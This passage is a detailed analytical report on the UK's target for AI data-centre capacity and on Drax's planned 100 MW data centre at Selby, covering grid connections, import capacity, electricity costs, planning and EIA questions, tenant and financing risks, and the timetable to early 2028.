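The government's case for hurrying rests on an estimate that the country will need 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030. In *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), HM Treasury justifies the figure by the national interest, arguing that the health service, defence and other critical services will come to depend on AI and should not rely almost entirely on computers in other countries, particularly if computing power becomes scarce worldwide. The 6 GW is therefore an estimate of what the country ought to have rather than what customers will pay for, so a shortfall would not prove that the grid had turned paying customers away.

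The UK has about 2 GW of data centres of all kinds, in more than 220 facilities. How much more it needs to build to reach the government's goal depends on whether that goal covers only AI data centres. The Treasury writes of 6 GW of AI data centres, which would mean building most of that capacity, since many existing sites do ordinary work such as hosting websites and company records. Clark and colleagues describe the same government estimate as 6 GW of data-centre capacity in general, which would leave about 4 GW to build.

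Ofgem's December count of the queue includes 8.2 GW of data centres due to connect by 2030, more than either version of the goal requires. If all of it connected on time, the grid would not prevent the country from meeting its target, although many projects with later dates would still be waiting.

NESO does not expect developers to build all the data centre capacity they have contracted for. Electrical Review's *Storage growth helps offset demand rise in NESO winter margin forecast* reports that NESO told Parliament to expect about 5.2 GW of connected data centres by 2030. That would be an increase of only 3.2 GW, about two-fifths of the contracted capacity. The total would miss 6 GW even if every existing data centre counted towards that figure. Boswall's *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend* also calls 6 GW by 2030 "a stretch".

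Contracted dates are not very reliable either. Earlier in the reform, NESO promised to protect the connection dates of 340 projects of various kinds. In February 2026, Ofgem reported that the date or connection point would change for 210 of them. The contracts for 2030 leave room for some delays, but not for delays on that scale combined with projects that fail for other reasons.

### Price, planning, finance and customers

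techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026) describes the queue as arguably the most significant barrier to data centres. techUK represents companies that would benefit from faster connections, but the developers' own choices support it to some extent. In NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), which reports the voluntary survey of November 2025, 81% of projects were open to a less convenient connection if it came sooner. They might take their power in stages, for example, or let the network cut their supply at busy times. Greenberg Traurig report about 117 active cases and enquiries from developers interested in the gas network as an alternative. Asking costs little, so neither figure reveals how many would go through with it.

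GridteamAI argues that electricity costs better explain why Britain has built so little. In the second half of 2025, very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour including taxes, the highest price among the 14 countries in the government's comparison. The median was 10.47p, and the French price was 6.23p. Electricity for a 100 MW data centre running at full power all year would cost about £191m in the UK and £92m at the median price. Clark and colleagues cite a think tank's finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States.

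Ofgem's model of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre gives a rough estimate of the cost of waiting. Without any new fee, the project's net present value (what its future profits are worth today, minus the investment) was £210m if the site connected in 2029, £163m in 2032 and £127m in 2035. A six-year delay would therefore cost the owner £83m, which is less than one year of the price difference. However, the same people don't always bear both costs. The operating costs in Ofgem's model are too low to include electricity, so the customer presumably pays for it separately. The model also leaves out what the customer loses by going without computing for six years, which could be far more than £83m for a company competing in AI.

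The price difference matters less if the computers are very expensive. Brookfield expects to spend £2.5bn on the first 100 MW at Drax. If the company wrote that off over five years, it would cost £500m a year, and the extra £99m for electricity would add about a fifth. A customer who needs computing inside the UK might accept that, but one who could put the same chips in France or Norway probably would not. The government plans to discount electricity from April 2027 for data centres in some of its AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for large projects. The largest discount, up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, would close about a fifth of the gap with the median.

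High electricity prices can lead a developer to pause or abandon a project, and they were part of the reason OpenAI paused its project in north-east England. They cannot explain why Nscale's data centre at Loughton, which has a customer and planning permission, has no power. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, expects that delay to last years. Price affects how many data centres are worth building in Britain, and the grid then limits when and where those can open. James (2026), in *Britain’s AI growth is blocked by guesswork-based grid pricing, not capacity*, disputes this division and blames the way the grid is priced.

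Planning seems to be a smaller obstacle. Most projects in NESO's survey did not yet have planning permission, but a developer with a connection date in the mid-2030s has no need to apply yet. Most respondents said the start of construction would take longest, while a smaller group said planning would. Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers of large ones can ask a government minister to decide instead of the council. But Clark and colleagues note that local opposition is growing.

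The evidence on finance is confusing. NESO's summary says "a significant majority" of all projects had reached financial commitment, but its chart shows 94 that had and 149 that had not. Among data centres, 71 projects totalling 21.6 GW reported a commitment, and 77 totalling 29.6 GW did not. Even 21.6 GW is more than three times the government's goal, and building it would cost about £205bn at Ofgem's average cost. Investors are unlikely to have firmly committed that much to projects that mostly lack planning permission. Developers also had an obvious reason to present themselves as ready, and NESO warns that the answers represent "developer intent, not confirmed deliverability".

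Customers are scarcer, and only 32% of the data centres in the survey had one. A lack of demand may not be the real bottleneck, because many of the others needed a firm connection date before a customer would sign. Without a customer, a developer has trouble raising money or proving to the network companies that its project is serious. Radiant needs an anchor tenant for Drax too, and a dependable date in early 2028 would give it an advantage over most of the sites competing for the same customers.

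## How the station's existing connection could supply the first 100 MW

The data centre can credibly open in early 2028 only if it can use equipment already in place, because a new high-voltage connection would probably take longer. Drax said in its *Trading Update* (2025) that the first phase would import power through "existing infrastructure and transformers previously used to support coal generation". Two of the six coal units have closed, and running 100 MW in reverse through some of the old equipment should be a modest engineering job. Drax also needs a contractual right to take the power, and it has published much less about that.

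### From the substation to the servers

The power would come from the 400,000-volt substation next to the station. Generators at Drax produce electricity at 23,500 volts, and a transformer on the site raises this to 400,000 volts, according to a Drax article on how power travels. To supply a data centre, a transformer would instead lower the voltage of power taken from the grid.

Drax has not said which transformers it would use. Each large unit at a power station normally has a generator transformer, which sends out the unit's power. Stations usually also have smaller station transformers, which bring in power for pumps, fans and start-up. A generator transformer from one of the old 660 MW coal units would have plenty of capacity, since 100 MW is about 15% of what it used to carry. However, it would deliver power at 23,500 volts, which is unusual for supplying customers in Britain, so the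 partners would need more transformers to change the voltage. Station transformers tend to deliver a more convenient voltage, but a single one might be too small.

The voltage has to stay high for most of the route. At a lower voltage, the same power needs a larger current, which wastes more energy as heat and requires thicker cables. Grid power travels on three conductors, and the current in each is the power divided by the voltage and by 1.73 (the square root of three). For 100 MW, this gives:

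| Stage | Voltage | Current in each conductor | Does it exist at Drax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation and transmission lines | 400,000 V | 144 A | Yes |
| Low-voltage side of a generator transformer | 23,500 V | 2,460 A | Yes, if Drax uses this type |
| Cables across the estate | 33,000 V (typical) | 1,750 A | No |
| Distribution around the data centre | 11,000 V (typical) | 5,250 A | No |
| Supply to the computer halls | 400 V (typical) | 144,000 A | No |

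No single cable could carry 144,000 amps, so a large data centre splits the load between dozens of transformers close to the computers. If the grid fails, batteries maintain the supply until backup generators start. Power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to direct current, and regulators beside the chips lower its voltage to about one volt.

The partners would have to build almost everything beyond the old transformers, including switchgear, cables, a substation for the data centre, backup power and the building. Data-centre contractors routinely install such equipment, which is generally easier to buy than 400,000-volt equipment.

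Drax would also need separate meters. If the data centre's power passes through the station's own transformers, the wiring will resemble that of a behind-the-meter supply, and only the metering and contracts will make it front-of-the-meter. A meter would record what the data centre uses, a supplier would buy that amount in the electricity market, and Drax would keep selling the station's whole output to others. Drax plans to manage the imports itself. Its chief executive, Will Gardiner, told investors in February 2026 that the company has significant experience helping customers buy power on the wholesale market and under long-term contracts, according to MarketBeat's *Drax Group H2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

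### How far the old equipment can be relied on

An existing grid connection can fail. In December 2025, a fault in the local network company's equipment cut off two of the four units at Cruachan, Drax's pumped-storage power station in Scotland. Drax expected the outage to continue into 2027 (*Half Year Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*, 2026). A data centre that depended on one such connection could have been idle for more than a year.

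Data centre customers normally expect at least two independent supply routes, each able to carry the full load. The two closed coal units should each have had a generator transformer, so Drax may have two available. But it has not published their age, condition or rating, and parts of the station are more than 50 years old. The partners may have to refurbish or replace some of the existing equipment, which would reduce the time they save by reusing it.

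Drax is also considering using grid power to spin the old units without burning fuel, so that their heavy rotating parts help keep the system's frequency stable. This would take far less power than a data centre, and the two might be able to share a transformer. Sharing would make maintenance harder to arrange, though, because switching off the transformer would interrupt both.

### What the 4 GW covers

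The half-year results support the view that Drax's 4 GW refers to export capacity. Drax calls the figure "grid connection capacity" there and says it is exploring ways to use "1.4GW of non-biomass grid access for new generation". A new generator needs export capacity, so at least 1.4 GW of the 4 GW must be export capacity.

NESO's public *TEC Register* lists each generation project with its customer, connection site, capacity already connected and any planned changes. It shows how much power a station may export but has no column for import capacity, so readers cannot use it to find out how much Drax may import.

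Gardiner came closest to claiming that Drax already has the import capacity. He said on the February call that quick access to "100 MW of in-feed", meaning power coming into the station, set the site apart, and that "Not many people have that 100 MW available." He may have meant a contractual right, spare transformers or an arrangement that Drax expected to reach with the network companies.

Drax's November announcement made Phase 1 subject to network approvals, which suggests that some were still outstanding. The two statements are compatible if Drax has import capacity for running the power station but needs permission to use it for a data centre, or if it has some import capacity but not enough for Phase 1.

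A coal station of this size could plausibly have had a large import allowance. A 660 MW coal unit might use around 5% of its output, or 33 MW, to run its pumps, fans and coal mills, so an agreement that allowed three units to start together from cold would have covered about 100 MW. This is only an illustration, but it would explain why Drax chose 100 MW for Phase 1.

The four biomass units still need power to start, however, and from April 2027 they will probably stop and start more often under a new government contract. Drax cannot give the data centre the import capacity that the units need to start. At the same assumed 33 MW each, restarting two units while the data centre was running would require 166 MW of import capacity in total. If "100MW of compute capacity" excludes cooling and losses, the total would be nearer 186 MW.

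In its descriptions of the project between December 2025 and 3 November 2026, Drax did not disclose:

- how much import capacity it holds, or how much of that the biomass units need;
- whether the network companies could interrupt the data centre's supply at busy times;
- whether it has applied to change its connection agreement;
- whether the network needs any reinforcement first.

These details matter more to the opening date than the 4 GW figure that Drax quotes in its announcements. Investors could next ask about them at Drax's capital markets day on 23 November. Drax's *Notice of Capital Markets Day* promised a trading update, slides and a webcast for the event.

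### Changing the connection agreement

If Drax does not already have the necessary rights, it can submit a modification application to change its existing connection agreement. Drax would tell NESO how much more power it wants to import, what the load is and when it would start. NESO would offer a revised agreement after the same kind of studies as for a new connection.

Developers who switched projects from batteries to data centres made the same kind of request, but their projects needed import capacity from the start because batteries charge from the grid. The developer of a 100 MW battery may be able to keep most of that capacity for a data centre. A power station has much less import capacity relative to its size, so Drax may be asking for a larger change.

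Drax's plan to manage the imports suggests that the company would remain NESO's customer and supply the data centre through the power station's existing connection. If Radiant or the Brookfield-Qai venture wanted its own agreement with NESO, it would probably have to apply for a new connection.

Whether Drax needs a new place in the queue depends on what it already holds and on the state of the network:

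| Drax's position | What it would need | Effect on the opening date |
|---|---|---|
| Enough spare import capacity | Agreement on the new load and its metering | Early 2028 looks realistic |
| Too little import capacity, but room on the network | A revised agreement, probably through an application round | Early 2028 is possible but tight |
| Too little import capacity and no room on the network | A revised agreement and reinforcement | Early 2028 is unlikely |

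Under the reformed rules, NESO deals with significant changes to existing agreements in the same rounds as new applications. An extra 100 MW of import would probably count as significant, so Drax would have to queue with other developers. It would easily pass the land test because it owns the site, but engineers would have to allow for projects that already hold firm offers.

The first quarter of 2028 is only 14 to 17 months after the announcement. A new application can take about a year, from waiting for a round to signing an offer. If Drax had not applied by November 2026, it would have had a few months at most after signing to complete any works. The partners would have to order equipment and start building before they knew the connection terms, or accept a later opening.

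If the network had room for only part of the load, Drax could accept a staged or interruptible connection. The data centre might open with 50 MW, for example, or agree to use its backup generators on the few evenings a year when the network is short of capacity. That could keep the 2028 date but would make the site less attractive to some customers.

### What the engineers would check

Transmission planners follow the Security and Quality of Supply Standard, which sets how well the network must cope when equipment fails. For a load between 60 MW and 300 MW, it broadly requires the network to keep supplying all but 20 MW if one circuit fails, and to restore the rest within three hours. If one circuit is out for maintenance and another fails, a 100 MW load may lose its whole supply until engineers restore one of them. A customer can ask for a connection with less backup if this does not harm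 other users.

The standard applies to the transmission network. The partners can decide how many transformers and cables to install on their own side of the connection, and would probably want more backup than the standard provides.

For Drax, engineers would run the usual network studies with the power station switched off, checking for overloaded equipment and voltages outside the permitted range. Voltage could be the harder problem, because large generators help support it while they run. When all the biomass units are off, the substation loses that support while the data centre still draws its full load.

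An AI data centre's demand can also rise or fall sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips working on one task may start and stop together. After a brief dip in voltage, the site may switch to its batteries and take its whole load off the grid at once. NESO already prepares for the sudden loss of power stations many times larger than 100 MW, so the national system should cope, but the voltage near Drax could still change too much.

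Engineers would also check the protection systems, which automatically disconnect equipment during a fault. Some of those at Drax may be set for a generator exporting power. They would need new settings, and perhaps new devices, if the same transformer were to supply a data centre with no generator running alongside it.

### The flow at three levels of output

Suppose that the data centre draws a steady 100 MW, and ignore the electricity that the power station itself uses. The flow between the site and the grid would then depend on how much the biomass units were generating:

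| Biomass output | Data centre's demand | Net flow at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 MW | 100 MW | 2,500 MW out to the grid |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | None |
| 0 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW in from the grid |

When the power station runs at full output, most or all of the data centre's electricity would physically come from the station's generators, and the lines leaving Drax would carry 100 MW less than before. When the generators are off, the lines would have to bring in the full 100 MW from other power stations.

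An output of exactly 100 MW is useful for the arithmetic but unlikely in practice. The station will usually produce several hundred megawatts or nothing, because each biomass unit can produce about 650 MW and large steam units cannot normally run steadily at 15% of their capacity. When an analyst asked on the February call whether Phase 1 could later move behind the meter, Gardiner left the possibility open but said that 100 MW was not enough to support a full unit.

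In all three cases, the data centre would buy its 100 MW from the grid, and Drax would have no duty to generate when the data centre needed power.

The station is likely to be idle more often by the time the data centre opens. In 2025 it generated a record 15 million MWh, equivalent to about 5,800 hours at full output. Its new Contract for Difference with the government covers only about 6 million MWh a year from April 2027 to March 2031. The station could produce that in about 2,300 hours at full output, or 26% of the year. Drax describes the contracted amount as about 30% of baseload output, presumably because it allows for maintenance.

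If Drax generated only the contracted 6 million MWh and always ran all four units together, the station would be off for about 6,450 hours a year. The data centre would use 645,000 MWh during those hours, nearly three-quarters of its annual consumption. The real figure could be much lower, because Drax may generate more than the contract covers, and the contracted amount alone could keep one unit running all year. However, Gardiner told investors that Drax expects to run all four units when demand is high and to buy back power it has already sold when demand is low, so long idle periods are likely.

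This pattern would suit the network fairly well, since the station would tend to be off when demand was low and the lines had spare capacity. Planners still cannot rely on it, because units break down and need maintenance. One was out of service for major maintenance in the summer of 2026. The contract also ends in 2031, when the data centre would be only three years old. The network must therefore be able to supply the data centre on a cold evening with the whole station off.

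Hunt (2026), in the City AM article *Drax unveils £20bn plans for new data centre*, described the project in the headline as "powered by burning wood". This is a fair description of the later phases. In Phase 1, the data centre would physically use wood-fired power whenever the station was running, but the new demand would not in itself require Drax to burn more wood. Other power stations, often gas-fired, might increase their output to meet it.

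### What 100 MW would do to the Yorkshire network

The network around Drax once carried almost 4 GW away from the coal station. 100 MW is about 2.5% of that, so the data centre alone is unlikely to overload the lines next to the site. The more serious risk is a shortage of capacity further away, because the network would have to bring power to Yorkshire from wherever it was available.

The effect would change with the weather. On windy days, so much power flows south from Scotland and northern England that some of the lines reach capacity. A data centre in Yorkshire would use a little of that power before it reached the bottlenecks further south. On a calm winter evening with Drax idle, the data centre would add to the power the region had to bring in.

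A planning record in Plota's *Land To East New Road Drax North Yorkshire* describes a 2 GW link from Peterhead in north-east Scotland to a new converter station at Drax, which cables would connect to the existing substation. The link's developers have been aiming to finish it in 2029, after Phase 1 of the data centre is due to open. At full power, the link would deliver 20 times the data centre's initial 100 MW. But it will carry mostly wind power, and planners cannot assume that Scotland will have any to spare on a calm evening.

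National Grid has also been reinforcing other parts of the Yorkshire network. Its *Yorkshire GREEN supergrid transformer deliveries near completion* describes the delivery of eight large transformers to new substations at Overton and Monk Fryston. The last one weighed 200 tonnes and was due to travel more than 50 miles by road from the docks at Teesport on a specialist vehicle. Phase 1 would need far fewer than eight transformers, but a developer that uses ones already on site avoids this kind of delivery.

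Whether the first 100 MW requires grid reinforcement may depend more on other projects than on its own size. Suppose the area could take another 400 MW of demand on the worst evening of the year, and other developers already held contracts for 350 MW. Drax's 100 MW would take the total 50 MW over the limit and might require reinforcement, even though the old lines next to the station could easily carry it. If some of those developers later dropped out, the same 100 MW would fit without reinforcement. Neither Drax nor its partners have published a study of how much spare capacity the area has.

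### Which delays the equipment removes

In Drax's *The UK needs to think differently about its electrical infrastructure*, the company's Richard Gwilliam called reusing old infrastructure "the fastest and most credible way" to support large new demand. He has a strong case on equipment, because manufacturers can take more than a year to deliver large transformers and high-voltage switchgear. A new site may also need a long cable route across other people's land, and space at a substation where the transmission owner can connect it. Drax can avoid much of this if its old equipment is in good condition.

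Gwilliam also hopes to avoid the long wait for reinforcement. That is possible only if the wider network already has room for the load, or if planners have already allowed for it in Drax's existing agreement. The equipment at Drax is not enough by itself, because a transformer there does not relieve an overloaded line elsewhere in Yorkshire.

The dates also suggest that equipment was not the main constraint. In December 2025, Drax said the data centre could operate as soon as 2027, but by November 2026 the target was the first quarter of 2028, even though the old transformers were there throughout. Drax spent part of that time finding partners, and it still needs planning permission, a tenant and the network approvals.

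Drax is a large and experienced power company that already owns a connected site, but it has still had to wait for grid connections elsewhere. In the same December update, it said that two of its three new gas-fired power stations were running late, mainly because the relevant authorities had delayed their grid connections. The comparison is imperfect because those stations needed new connections.

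"Bypassing the queue" would be accurate if Drax already has 100 MW of spare import capacity. It would then need only technical approval, because it obtained its rights before most of today's applicants joined the queue. If it has to request more import capacity, it would avoid some construction work but would still have to queue. Judging by Gardiner's comments, Drax probably has at least some of the capacity, but it still needs network approvals, so some details are probably unsettled. Until Drax publishes the figure, it is safest to say only that it has an advantage over new applicants.

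The difference matters commercially because Phase 1 would pay for grid electricity like any other large user. On the February call, Barclays analyst Dominic Nash suggested that speed would be the only real competitive advantage of a front-of-the-meter data centre at Drax. That advantage largely disappears if the approvals take as long as they would elsewhere.

### The queue-jumping objection

Developers in the demand queue could reasonably object if a project announced in late 2025 opened in early 2028, because some of them may not connect until the late 2030s.

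Drax can reply that the transformers are idle. They stand on its own land, and leaving them unused would not help a developer elsewhere in Yorkshire connect any sooner. If the data centre uses only idle equipment and spare network capacity, it can open early without delaying anyone else.

This reply works for the transformers but may not work for the lines behind them, which other customers share. A developer near Selby might have a firm offer for 2031, when a new line will make room for its 100 MW. If Drax's existing agreement already includes another 100 MW of import, planners should have allowed for that in their studies, and the developer's date should not change. But if the network has 100 MW of room before 2031 and NESO gives it to Drax as new capacity, the developer can no longer use that room to connect early.

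Even if Drax already held the rights, the developer might still complain, because Drax may no longer need all the import capacity the station had with six units. If Drax had given up the surplus, NESO could have offered it to the next project in line. But Drax continued to run four units, so it had some reason to keep its connection intact while it decided what to do with the rest of the estate.

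Generators and batteries waiting to export have less reason to object to Phase 1. It would use no export capacity, and it would reduce the flow out of Drax when the station was running. Their stronger objection is that Drax has 1.4 GW of grid access that its biomass units do not use, while other companies wait years to connect new power stations. Drax wants to keep that capacity for its own future generation.

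Before the Brookfield deal, Gardiner told investors that he expected the data centre to be largely a source of capital for Drax, which would sell "powered land" and then supply electricity to the customer. The terms may have changed. The price of such land depends partly on how long others must wait for a grid connection, so Drax's shareholders would benefit from a shortage of connections, although electricity customers have paid for much of the network that makes the site valuable.

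Drax supports NESO's decision to give more priority to viable and strategically important projects. By that standard, Phase 1 has a good claim to an early connection, because it has land, much of the electrical equipment and well-funded partners. Its claim would be stronger if it also had a tenant and planning permission, as some projects in the queue do.

The project could do only limited harm nationally, since 100 MW is less than 0.1% of the demand queue. But it could delay a developer connecting to the same part of the network by several years. NESO could resolve much of the argument by publishing each site's import capacity, as it already does for export capacity. Other developers could then see whether Drax was using capacity it already held or asking for more.

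## What the first phase still needs before it can open

Network approval is one of five conditions that Phase 1 has to meet. Drax listed them in its stock-exchange notice of 3 November 2026:

| Condition | Who decides | Usual time | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | North Yorkshire Council, unless a minister takes over the decision | 13 weeks from a valid application, often longer | Drax was still preparing the application |
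| Regulatory and network approvals | NESO, the transmission owner and government bodies | About a year for a new connection request, less if Drax already holds the rights | Outstanding |
| An acceptable tenant | The partners and the tenant | No standard time | Radiant was looking for one |
| Commercial agreements | The partners, the tenant and their suppliers | Several months, alongside other work | The partners had agreed to develop a partnership |
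| Final investment decisions | Each party separately | Weeks, once the rest is in place | No party had made one |

The 13 weeks is the statutory period for a major planning application, but the times for agreements and investment decisions are rough estimates. The conditions also depend on each other. Investors will want a tenant. A tenant will want a firm opening date, which depends on planning and the network.

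### How the target moved to 2028

Drax had not yet submitted a planning application when it set its original 2027 target in December 2025, according to Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* (2025). In its annual results the following February, Drax (2026) kept the goal of 100 MW from 2027, subject to consents, a full assessment of the investment case and a commercial structure.

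The trading update in April still mentioned a data centre of about 100 MW but gave no opening date. In September, Drax said it aimed to submit the application "in the coming months". In November, it set the new target of the first quarter of 2028 and again said the planning process would start in the coming months.

Preparation has been delayed by more than the opening date. When Drax first announced the plan, it had almost 25 months until the end of 2027. By 3 November 2026, it had less than 17 months until the end of March 2028, and the application was still being prepared. Finding partners has largely settled the question of commercial structure that Drax raised in February, but there is now much less time for the remaining work.

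### The planning application

Drax sent the council an outline of the project around the end of 2025. In *Plans to build data centre at Drax power station*, Willis called it a planning application for two three-storey buildings totalling about 4,960 square metres, on storage land north of the power station. But Drax was still preparing a planning application ten months later, so the outline was probably a request for a screening opinion, in which the council decides whether a project needs an Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA). An EIA is a detailed study of a project's likely effects, which the developer must submit with its application.

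Radiant now leads the design, so it may have changed since then. About 640 racks could run on 100 MW. If 4,960 square metres is the total floor area, each rack would have less than 8 square metres, including its share of the space for corridors and cooling and electrical equipment. If the figure is only the ground area, three storeys would provide a more comfortable 23 square metres or so per rack. If the partners need much larger buildings, the council might have to screen the project again.

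The council ruled that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment (EIA). According to Foxglove's *North Yorkshire Council*, a campaign page that asks supporters to object, the council accepted Drax's claim that the effects would be "of local significance only". The ruling saves Drax time, because an EIA often takes many months to prepare and would extend the council's deadline for a decision from 13 weeks to 16.

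However, opponents could challenge the ruling. Foxglove and the charity Global Action Plan took legal action over a 90 MW data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire, which the government had approved without an EIA. In January 2026 the government accepted that the court should cancel the permission. Burges Salmon's *Data centres is there still a green light for new proposals* explains that the decision not to require an EIA had relied on measures to reduce the environmental effects, but the permission did not oblige the developer to carry them out. In April, nine months after the original approval, the developer accepted binding environmental conditions, according to Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026).

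North Yorkshire Council could avoid the same mistake by writing any measures it relies on into the permission. A harder problem is that Drax now presents the 100 MW as the first phase of a development more than ten times as large. Developers are not allowed to split a project into parts to avoid an EIA, and campaigners could argue that the council should have considered all three phases together. Drax could reply that the later phases have no design yet and would need their own applications.

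Opponents can act before planning permission is granted. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Response from the Secretary of State re screening opinion* (2024), a letter about a different North Yorkshire project, confirms that anyone may ask the minister to overrule a council's screening decision. If the minister overruled the decision on Drax, the partners would have to prepare an EIA and would almost certainly miss their target of the first quarter of 2028.

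### Consultation and local reaction

Drax expected public consultation to begin in November 2026. Its project page, updated that month, links to a community consultation but gives no start date, so it is unclear whether residents could comment by early December. On the page, Drax describes the project as at "an early stage". The partners expect to set up a community benefits fund but have not said how much they would put into it.

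Local politicians have mostly welcomed the plans. Keir Mather, the MP for Selby and Kippax, said he supported investment in the local economy and wanted the plans to protect jobs at the power station. The BBC's *Drax* news page reported in February 2026 that up to 350 jobs across the company's British and American operations could be at risk.

North Yorkshire Council has backed a data centre at Drax. It joined Drax and the University of York in a bid to make the site one of the government's AI Growth Zones, and local leaders quoted in York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority's *York and North Yorkshire stands ready to deliver pioneering AI Growth Zone* predicted new careers for the county's workforce. The government rejected the bid, the Russian technology site ServerNews reported in October in *Великобритания отклонило заявку на создание 1,2-ГВт «углеродно-отрицательного» ИИ ЦОД* (2026).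 Councillors must still decide the application on planning grounds, and objectors may question whether a council that promoted the site can judge it fairly.

Most of the organised opposition comes from groups that object to burning wood for power. The Stop Burning Trees Coalition's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre* asks supporters to write to Brookfield, Radiant and Qai urging them to abandon the partnership. Biofuelwatch says it is working with legal advisers and local groups to oppose planning applications. Their main argument applies more directly to the later phases than to the first, which would buy its power from the grid.

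Recent decisions suggest that the council is more likely to approve Phase 1 than to refuse it. In September 2026 its strategic planning committee allowed Drax to dig up to 23.5 million tonnes of ash from a mound beside the station, work that could continue until 2045. *Decades of ash to be moved from Drax* (Willis, 2026) reports only three objections from residents, who were worried about dust, noise, lighting and the landscape. *Elsham data centre approved despite climate emissions concerns* (Barber, 2026) reports that councillors voted unanimously in May to give outline permission to a much-criticised data centre at Elsham in North Lincolnshire. But Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* notes that Buckinghamshire Council refused the Iver scheme twice, although that site was in the Green Belt, where planning rules are much stricter.

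### Regulatory approvals

Stan reported in November that Drax was already working with the grid operator, but Drax has not said when it expects network approval or which regulatory approvals it needs. It probably needs an environmental permit for the backup generators, because the Environment Agency requires one for sites with more than 50 MW of fuel input. Diesel generators turn only about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so generators that could supply 100 MW of electricity would need about 250 MW of fuel input. A decision on a permit can take many months.

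The government may also review the investment on national security grounds, because a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would help pay for the data centre. A refusal seems unlikely, because Chris McDonald, the science and investment minister, called the Qatari and Brookfield investment "a strong vote of confidence in the UK" on the day of the announcement.

### Why Radiant wants a tenant first

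Radiant had not announced an anchor tenant by early November. Building without one would be risky because an empty data centre is expensive. If Brookfield's worldwide cost split applies to the £2.5bn first phase, about £1.4bn would go on computing hardware. Financing the full £2.5bn at an assumed 8% a year would cost £17m a month, and the hardware would lose another £24m a month in value if it depreciated evenly over five years. A finished but empty site would therefore cost the partners about £40m a month before electricity and staff.

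The partners could reduce this risk by building first and ordering the chips only once they had a customer. Financing the £1.1bn alone would cost about £7m a month. But the tenant may affect the design. Racks of 200 kW need different cooling and cabling from racks of 130 kW, and changing these after construction starts is slow and costly. Some tenants might want to install their own chips, which would change how much Brookfield and Qai had to invest.

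A signed contract also makes it easier to borrow. Lenders can assess whether a large company is likely to pay its rent for ten or fifteen years, but they have little evidence of what AI computing will sell for in 2032. This is presumably why Drax specifies an "acceptable" tenant, because lenders would be wary of a start-up that wanted all 100 MW but might run out of money.

The tenant has the opposite worry, that it will commit to a building that opens late. The usual solution is a conditional contract, which the tenant signs before the approvals are in place but can leave if the developer fails to obtain them or misses an agreed opening date. If Radiant cannot find a tenant on such terms, the partners have to delay construction or start at their own risk. Each month of delay would push back the opening by about a month, even if the planning permission and grid connection were ready.

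### Contracts and investment decisions

The partners still have to settle the price or rent for the land, who pays for the electrical works, how Drax charges for managing the power imports, and who bears the loss if the connection is late. They also need contracts with builders and equipment suppliers. Lawyers can draft most of this while the council considers the planning application, but the partners cannot fix terms that depend on the tenant or the network until they have those details.

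Each party then decides whether to invest, and they may decide differently because they are risking different things. Drax has set aside up to about £2bn for growth between 2025 and 2031, and by February 2026 it had committed about £0.5bn to battery projects. It could not comfortably fund a £2.5bn data centre, so its decision is mainly about the use of its land and grid connection. The Brookfield-Qai venture has far more money to lose if the tenant fails or the chips become obsolete.

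### Working back from March 2028

To meet their target, the partners need to open the data centre by 31 March 2028. How late they could get planning permission and still meet that date depends mostly on how long construction takes, which varies widely. The American developer Crusoe took about 15 months to bring the first two buildings of its AI campus at Abilene, Texas, into operation in 2025. Google took about 20 months to build its data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London. Equinix expects its project near Waltham Cross to take about four years.

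This timetable assumes that the council decides in 13 weeks and that construction starts a month after planning permission, to allow for detailed planning conditions and the final investment decisions. It also assumes that the tenant signs by the time the council decides and that the network is ready when the partners need it.

| Construction and fitting out | Submit the application by | Planning permission and tenant by | Start construction by |
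|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | End of January 2027 | End of April 2027 | End of May 2027 |
| 12 months | End of November 2026 | End of February 2027 | End of March 2027 |
| 15 months, as at Abilene | End of August 2026 | End of November 2026 | End of December 2026 |
| 20 months, as at Waltham Cross | End of March 2026 | End of June 2026 | End of July 2026 |

Drax was still preparing its application in November and had not yet consulted the public, so only the 10-month schedule looks achievable. On that schedule, the partners need planning permission and a signed tenant by about the end of April 2027. They would also have to build faster than Crusoe did at Abilene, although Phase 1 is smaller and could use prefabricated modules that arrive with much of the equipment already installed.

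Electrical equipment makes the schedule tighter still. If installing and testing the computers takes three months, grid power and cooling have to be working by the end of December 2027. Switchgear or generators that take a year to arrive would have to be ordered by December 2026, before the partners had planning permission or a tenant. They could place some orders at their own risk, or use equipment that Brookfield's other data-centre companies have already ordered. The large transformers already at Drax may also help.

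Chips are less likely to cause a delay. If Nvidia could deliver within six months, Radiant could order as late as the end of June 2027, after signing a tenant. As an investor, Nvidia has a reason to supply Radiant, though many larger customers will want the same chips.

The schedule also leaves no time for a legal challenge. Opponents have six weeks to bring one after the council grants permission. If the council granted it at the end of April, the deadline would fall in mid-June, about two weeks after construction had to start. Lenders often wait for the deadline to pass before they release money. A challenge would not automatically stop construction, but it could make lenders wait much longer.

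If Drax applies at the end of January 2027 and everything else goes to plan, a 15-month build would finish at the end of August 2028 and a 20-month build at the end of January 2029. These dates are more realistic for the full 100 MW than the first quarter of 2028. The partners could still partly meet their target by opening one of the two buildings, or a single computer hall, while they finished the rest, which would fit Drax's wording of "up to 100MW, operational from Q1 2028".

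## How the later phases would take power from the station itself

In Phases 2 and 3, the biomass units would supply the data centre through cables inside the estate, under a long-term contract called a power purchase agreement. Drax describes this as "around-the-clock power". Until April 2031, the arrangement needs the government's consent because the station will be under a subsidy contract that pays it to generate for only about a quarter of the year.

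### What the grid would still do

Each of the four biomass units can produce 645 MW. A 500 MW data centre would take 78% of one unit's output, a level that a large steam unit can supply steadily. The other 145 MW could go to the grid, along with any power the data centre suddenly stopped using, because Drax has plenty of export capacity.

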